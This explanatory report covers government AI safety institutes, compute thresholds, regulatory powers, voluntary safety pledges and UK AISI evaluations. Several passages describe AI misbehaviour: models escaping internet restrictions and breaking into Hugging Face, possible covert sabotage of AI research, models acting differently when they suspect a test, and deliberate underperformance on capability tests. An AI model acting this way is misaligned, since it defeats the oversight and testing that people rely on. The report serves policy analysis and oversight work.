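# Government AI safety institutes for advanced AI: mandate, design and legal powers

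## Advanced AI, deployed AI and the powers a public institute can hold

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies the most capable AI models. These frontier models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, summarise a contract or plan a chemistry experiment. Even their developers find out what they can do largely by trying them. Several governments have set up institutes since 2023 to gain their own knowledge of such models, often before the public can use them. Most institutes cannot give orders, unlike regulators, which apply binding rules and punish those who break them. Few institutes have a statutory footing, meaning an act of the legislature that establishes them or sets out their tasks or powers.

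The first institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an expert team that the British government formed in 2023. Britain launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November of that year. The United States created its own institute at the same time. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper, gave the British institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The government added that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link the institutes of ten countries and the European Union in a network. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the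 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### From training to release

A developer first pre-trains a model by feeding it trillions of words and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks now involve running programs and using tools over many steps, so a model can affect real computers while still in training.

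OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model stays in a closed environment without internet access during research, because OpenAI does not think its methods for making a model behave as intended can yet prevent harm by themselves. The company monitors everything the model produces and can halt the output within 35 seconds of an order. Research runs can also be larger than ordinary public use. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work on their own) to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

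Internal testing overlaps with all this. Developers check for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the leading companies have promised to publish a safety framework, a plan that lists these abilities and what the company will do if it finds one. Before a model leaves the closed environment, OpenAI also tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replays records of its staff's programming sessions to see how the new model tends to behave.

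The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees start to use the model for their real work. At OpenAI, the model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk.

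The public seldom learns how long developers use a model internally before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects the few known figures. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. The only figure it gives for GPT-5 is the three weeks that outside testers had access, so the internal period may have been longer. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

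Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because of its jump in capabilities. It limited the release to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. General release, the last stage, brings many more users, including people who try to make the model do harm. The developer usually publishes its test results at this point in a system card. If a safety institute evaluates the model before deployment, it tends to do so in the weeks just before general release.

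Companies never release some models. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, possibly permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. A rule that applies on release would not cover a model kept in-house.

### Risks before release and harms in use

An AI model can pose several risks before any customer uses it. Testing may reveal a dangerous capability, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the company's forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a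 model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended networks is already dangerous on its developer's own machines.

A model may also act outside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. The general danger is called loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot readily stop it.

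A model can be stolen as soon as training has produced something worth stealing. Anyone who copies its weights (the parameters, stored as files) has the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is no easier for outside hackers to steal than a released one, and may be harder. They worry more about employees and contractors, who already have access.

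Internal use carries its own risks when nobody outside the company supervises it and the company does so only loosely. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A model that writes training code or grades other models could also corrupt the next generation unnoticed if training had given it aims that its developers did not intend. When Stix and colleagues described this scenario in April 2025, it was a forecast with little public evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that a model can escape its confinement, but it did not show covert sabotage of research. Outsiders would struggle to find evidence for or against such sabotage because companies disclose so little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities of their internal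 models, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and how the company governs them.

Products already in use cause different kinds of harm, and much more law covers them. An employer whose hiring tool marks down women is liable under the same statutes that cover a prejudiced manager, the Equality Act 2010 in Britain and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in the United States. Software that diagnoses patients generally counts as a medical device, so Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the American Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence about it. A patient harmed by a mistake may be able to sue. Legislators have had to write newer rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share a faked intimate image without consent, and gave the communications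 regulator Ofcom powers over the platforms. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

British policy has rested on this division of labour for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive governments told existing regulators to govern the use of AI, each in its own field, and did not regulate its development. This approach leaves gaps in coverage. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (Tony Blair Institute, 2024) points out that educational technology has no regulator and that misinformation cuts across many sectors. It also compares the £10 million budgeted to build up existing regulators' AI skills with the £400 million for the safety institute up to the end of the decade.

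More money would help those regulators deal with biased software or faulty diagnoses, but it would do little to help them oversee a model in training. Their powers mostly apply to cases involving a patient, a job applicant or a viewer, and a model still on its developer's own servers has none of these yet. The institutes are meant to examine models at this stage, although their work partly overlaps with the regulators'. The UK government also put bias and psychological harm on its institute's first list of testing priorities, and criminal misuse mostly happens after release, though a test before release can give warning of it.

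### The compute threshold

If the state wants to act before release, it has to know which models deserve attention while they are still in training, or even earlier. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which a model falls under a rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists other advantages of using compute: it is easy to calculate, the companies that rent out the computers can verify it without revealing trade secrets, and it rises with the cost of training, so small firms stay out of scope.

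A rule of thumb gives the amount for pre-training:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to see how each parameter should change takes about four more.

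Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The example would take about 190,000 of these chips a week at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

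This model lies between the two most important compute thresholds. It is above 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", so its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. It is below 10²⁶, the threshold in California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, and in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from the lower threshold to the higher one in around twenty months.

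Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to its risk. A very large model may be fairly harmless, while a small one that specialises in biology may be dangerous. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover different models from the ones its drafters intended.

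Improvements after pre-training are a further problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise a model's capabilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. In the example above, that is equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations, well past the higher threshold, while the formula still gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. They still preferred to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually took only about 1% as much compute. That reason is much weaker now that developers have moved much more computation into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The preamble to the EU's act already suggests counting everything a developer does to improve the model before deployment.

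The compute threshold is still useful. Heim and Koessler want it used as a first filter to decide which models a public body examines, with capability tests then deciding what the developer must do. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in the law, but its Preparedness Framework does not.

### Six powers

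A public body's legal powers determine what it can do about a model it has noticed. The six powers distinguished below are ordered from least to most intrusive for the developer.

1. To ask. The body requests information or access, and the company may decline. The British institute has worked on this basis from the start.
2. To receive information by law. The company must report whether it wants to or not. As Delaney and colleagues set out, SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
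3. To compel access for testing. Officials, or experts whom they appoint, run their own tests on the model. A company's report can only contain what the company thought to look for.
4. To require safety measures. In a weak form, the law makes a developer follow a plan that it wrote itself. California and New York do this, and neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. In a strong form, the state prescribes the measures, for instance that training must take place without an internet connection.
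5. To delay or forbid training, use or release. An order against release leaves the developer free to go on using the model internally, so it matters which of these activities the law names.
6. To punish. Fines or other penalties follow a breach. They may deter the next one, but they cannot bring back stolen weights.

A country does not have to adopt these powers in sequence. It can fine developers that fail to report without giving officials any right to test, or it can let a minister block a release based on the developer's own results. In the second arrangement, the minister would know only what the developer had chosen to measure, even though the power to block a release sounds tougher than a fine.

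When a testing power takes effect matters as much as how strong it is. A right to test models before general release would not have covered Mythos Preview, because Anthropic planned no general release. A right to test before any outsider gets access would have covered it, but could still have left the first weeks of internal use unexamined. SB 53 expressly mentions internal use, but the EU's AI Act does not, so lawyers can dispute whether the Act applies. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that most could cover internal deployment if one reads the word "deploy" broadly. A company with a valuable unreleased model would have a strong incentive to argue in court for a narrower reading.

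Other fields already have controls that apply before sale. Stix and colleagues point to the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which include risk assessments and limits on who may handle the material inside an organisation. But the officials who apply those rules have better tests. The UK government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of an AI system's capabilities, and a body with the power to forbid a system would sometimes have to decide whether to do so based on such evaluations.

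## The Seoul commitments: what AI companies promised and what they did

Governments began with the mildest of these powers, asking AI companies for voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. These are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The White House obtained the first set in July 2023. A pledge on testing followed at Bletchley Park that November, and the British and South Korean governments announced a more detailed set at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

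### Three sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises, according to the White House's July 2023 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight promises. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who reported flaws. The other four promises concerned public trust: marking AI-generated images and sound, reporting what models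 can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using AI on large problems such as climate change.

The document ran to three pages and left most of the detail to the companies. For instance, they promised to empower their trust and safety teams but didn't say what a team could do if a manager overruled it. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a way to monitor whether they did.

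Under the narrower Bletchley pledge, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the British institute this access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, the government replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

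Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and they came from more countries than the White House group. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the large American developers along with Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

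This last promise went well beyond the White House text because it covered development, and so could stop a model that the public would never see. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could keep commercially sensitive information from the public, and it could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

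### What the companies did

Wang and colleagues turned the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or limits which employees can access model weights. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest with their colleagues.

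The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the American safety institute access to their models.

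These scores measure disclosure. A company may guard its weights well but choose not to describe how, and apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also earned some points for things they would probably have done anyway. For example, all sixteen publicly report what their models can do, which helps them advertise those models. The 53.3% is therefore a fair measure of how much the public can verify, but it is weak evidence of whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour.

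The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, four more companies had signed, making twenty in all. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contained twelve frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from newcomers, Magic and Nvidia. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

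The number was still twelve in December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the same group. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, still showed no framework for Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-source developers, and that customers can build in the safety controls they need because Mistral publishes its weights. This reply does not address the Seoul promise, which concerned what Mistral itself would do before it published anything.

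Some of the published frameworks also omit the strongest promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signers had published a plan for keeping the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy.

A dispute about Google showed how hard it is to establish that a company has broken such a promise. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, until mid-April. It published a fuller card later that month. The delay mattered because Google had found the model markedly better at cyberattack tasks. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported that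 the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold", which is set below the level the company considers dangerous.

In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models, including the one in dispute, went through rigorous safety checks. In April it had said that the model's first release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The Seoul text supports neither side clearly. Companies promised to report publicly on their models, but the text sets no date for this and does not define deployment. The public was already using the model in March, so Google's distinction between experimental and general release is not very persuasive, but nobody had the authority to rule on it.

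### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous capability and adequate safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

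Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

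Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had expected to know when a model crossed one of its thresholds, but tests often left it unsure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American federal government had not.

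Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that case and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which Anthropic itself considers likely. The public will probably have less assurance than before that the company will stop, but more information about the risks of its models, because the new policy requires a public report on them every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

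The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. That makes four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first,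 and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety criticised the February decision on pauses.

The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The company's own documents show the weakening, but the February change was not quiet, since Anthropic announced it with a long explanation. Anthropic is also not clearly worse than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair Max Tegmark signed the statement, had given it the highest grade of the nine companies in July, though only a C+.

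Twelve days later, Anthropic delayed a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Evidently, a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause only in general release, whereas the old policy provided for a halt to development. Anthropic also decides by itself when the pause ends.

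### The case for voluntary pledges

Voluntary pledges can be secured faster than laws. The first seven companies signed the White House pledges eight months after ChatGPT launched, while California passed its law on frontier models more than two years after that. A legislature would have struggled to write sensible rules in July 2023, when no company had yet published a safety framework and few people knew how to test for the relevant dangers. Despite their criticism, Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches.

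The pledges also helped government institutes start testing models. In 2024 neither Britain nor the United States had a law entitling officials to examine a model before release, but the British institute could point to a promise made at Bletchley, and the American institute obtained its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is uncertain how much of this the pledges caused, since the companies had their own reasons to want expert government testers.

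Safety frameworks are probably the most durable result of the Seoul commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own within months of Anthropic's, and Seoul spread the practice to companies that might not have written one otherwise. Anthropic says its own framework pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks for their rules. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but GovAI makes the same point, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve of them, also treats the frameworks as a source for legislation. Legislators could start from documents that companies were already using, but a law that binds a company to its own framework may require less after the company rewrites it.

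### Rewriting one promise as law

A law could remove part of Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge, because it would also bind the company's domestic competitors, though not its foreign ones. But a legislature would have to settle several matters that the signers left open before it could turn the Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below a threshold, into law.

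The first is who sets the threshold. Companies draw different lines for the same danger. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind looks at the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the European Union set out at Seoul to develop shared thresholds before the Paris summit. They had not agreed on any by the time that summit ended. A statute would have to set the threshold or appoint a body to do it. It would also have to choose what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes a limit on capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon, from a limit on risk, such as a given rise in the probability of a given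 amount of damage. The limit on risk is closer to what the public cares about but much harder to measure, so the paper recommends using it to decide where to set the capability limits.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Outside testers would reduce this problem, but they would get the same ambiguous results as Anthropic did. The statute therefore needs to assign the burden of proof, either to the developer to show that the model is below the threshold or to the state to show that it is above.

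Companies also need a rule for when to assess risks. The Seoul signers promised to do so before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Anthropic's 2024 framework was more exact, requiring a full assessment whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing power, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. A legislature could adopt similar intervals and add a test before internal use begins.

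Under the Seoul text, the company decides what happens when it disagrees with the testers, and it is not always clear who within the company makes that decision. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override its safety advisers, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. Anthropic itself wrote in February that third parties should ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. To require this, a statute would have to name the third party, provide for an appeal, and specify whether the model stays switched off during the appeal.

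The Seoul signers accepted no penalty for a breach beyond embarrassment. A law would need at least an order to stop and a fine large enough to outweigh the profit from carrying on. Put together, the duty might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

> A developer must test a covered model for the dangerous capabilities the regulator has listed. It must do so before anyone uses the model internally, after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. It must give the regulator the results and access to the model. Unless the results show that the model lacks these capabilities, the developer must stop training, using and offering it until the regulator accepts that safeguards keep the risk below the prescribed level. The regulator must decide within 30 days. The developer may appeal to a tribunal, but the duty to stop continues during the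 appeal. A developer that breaches this duty is liable to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

This wording places the burden of proof on the developer, so a model with ambiguous results, like those Anthropic described for biology, would have to stay switched off until the regulator was satisfied. If the regulator bore the burden, the model could stay in use.

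## The UK AI Security Institute: testing that depends on consent

British law does not oblige developers to let officials test their models, so the AI Security Institute relies on the companies' consent. It has still evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

### Mandate and place in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its government page that its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks, and it advises allied governments as well as British ministers.

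AISI got its present name in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been among its testing priorities in 2023. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. In June 2026, though, its listed research areas still included social questions, such as how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

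At that time AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the government. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a group that reports directly to the Prime Minister. These changes bring AISI closer to the Prime Minister. Parliament did not have to vote on the new name or the move, because no act had created the institute. For the same reason, a future government could narrow AISI's work or close it without a vote.

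### Hiring specialists inside a ministry

In June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It could also award over £15 million in research grants and had priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. In October the press reported an extra £120 million for AISI.

This design lets the government move quickly. A new regulator needs an act of Parliament, which can take years, but a minister can set up a team within a department as soon as there is funding. AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that the institute owed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent.

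Talent was probably the hardest of these to get. Civil service posts normally go to whoever wins an open competition, though the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, can allow exceptions, such as short-term appointments and secondments. The pay is also modest by the standards of AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Candidates may accept the lower pay partly because AISI can show them models that hardly anyone outside the companies has seen.

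Many of the staff came from those companies. Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and AISI hired researchers from Google DeepMind's London offices. CEPA thinks this helped the companies trust the institute. These ties could also make AISI reluctant to criticise its staff's former employers, although it has published some uncomfortable findings about their models.

### From agreement to publication

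An evaluation starts with an agreement with the developer. According to CEPA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with AISI before deployment. Usually, the testers can send tasks to the model and record what it does, while the company keeps the weights. AISI says it also gets privileged access to the companies' development methods, which helps it advise them on safety decisions.

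The testers then measure how much the model can do, or help someone else do, with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also attack its safeguards to see whether a user could get around them. They test whether the model acts as its developer intended, whether people can keep it under control, and whether it could copy itself or do AI research without help.

AISI reports what it finds to the company, which can fix problems before releasing the model. In 2025, AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5's safeguards that, according to CEPA, would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. This kind of cooperation suits safeguard flaws because the company also wants to know about them. It would be harder to sustain if a finding called for months of delay.

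AISI also publishes many of its results, and its testing software, Inspect, is freely available and used by other national institutes and independent evaluators. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. After the tests, the developer alone decides what happens to a model. The government has disclaimed responsibility for release decisions since AISI's founding.

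### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far. Both OpenAI models were already public by then. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a practice network that testers can attack without harming anyone. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, but that one imitated a small, weakly defended company.

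AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches individual machines for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

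AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. An ordinary customer could not easily have repeated the test, because the public version of Astra refuses most requests for prohibited cyber assistance. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of its own testers' attempts to trick it into giving such assistance, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in that title presumably refer to an especially fast run, since Zorz gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2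 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

But even a 78% success rate at this price would be alarming, since an attacker could simply try again.

The more serious doubts are about how closely the network resembled a real one. It had automatic protection but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. All this made the task easier. On the other hand, most real networks are larger and messier, with old equipment and careless users, and AISI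 thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-protected network by themselves, but weaker evidence about how they would fare against an organisation with active defenders.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI concluded that the results support this rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. One simulated network cannot establish the first ability, but Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also fits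 the ratings, since OpenAI had rated that model "High", one level lower.

An outside check on a company's rating is valuable, but this case was easy because OpenAI had already given its models the highest danger rating on its scale, so AISI had no reason to dispute it. If a company rated a model too low, AISI could publish its disagreement, provided it had access to the model, but it could not change the rating or require the safeguards that go with a higher one.

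The British government needed no power over OpenAI to use the result. After AISI published it, the NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand attacks.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The model may not have been convinced of this, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but testers can no longer tell whether it does from its good behaviour alone.

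A simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the testers will see it misbehave in only

0.04 × 10% = 0.4%

of their scenarios. They would underestimate the problem by a factor of 25. The 10% is invented, and so is the assumption that suspicion makes the model behave perfectly, but the example shows why running more tests of the same kind would not help.

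A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability. A model cannot break into Zero Energy by pretending, so success counts whether or not it recognised the test. Failure is less reliable evidence, because a model could hold back on purpose. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol did this, but an institute has to rule it out before declaring an ability absent.

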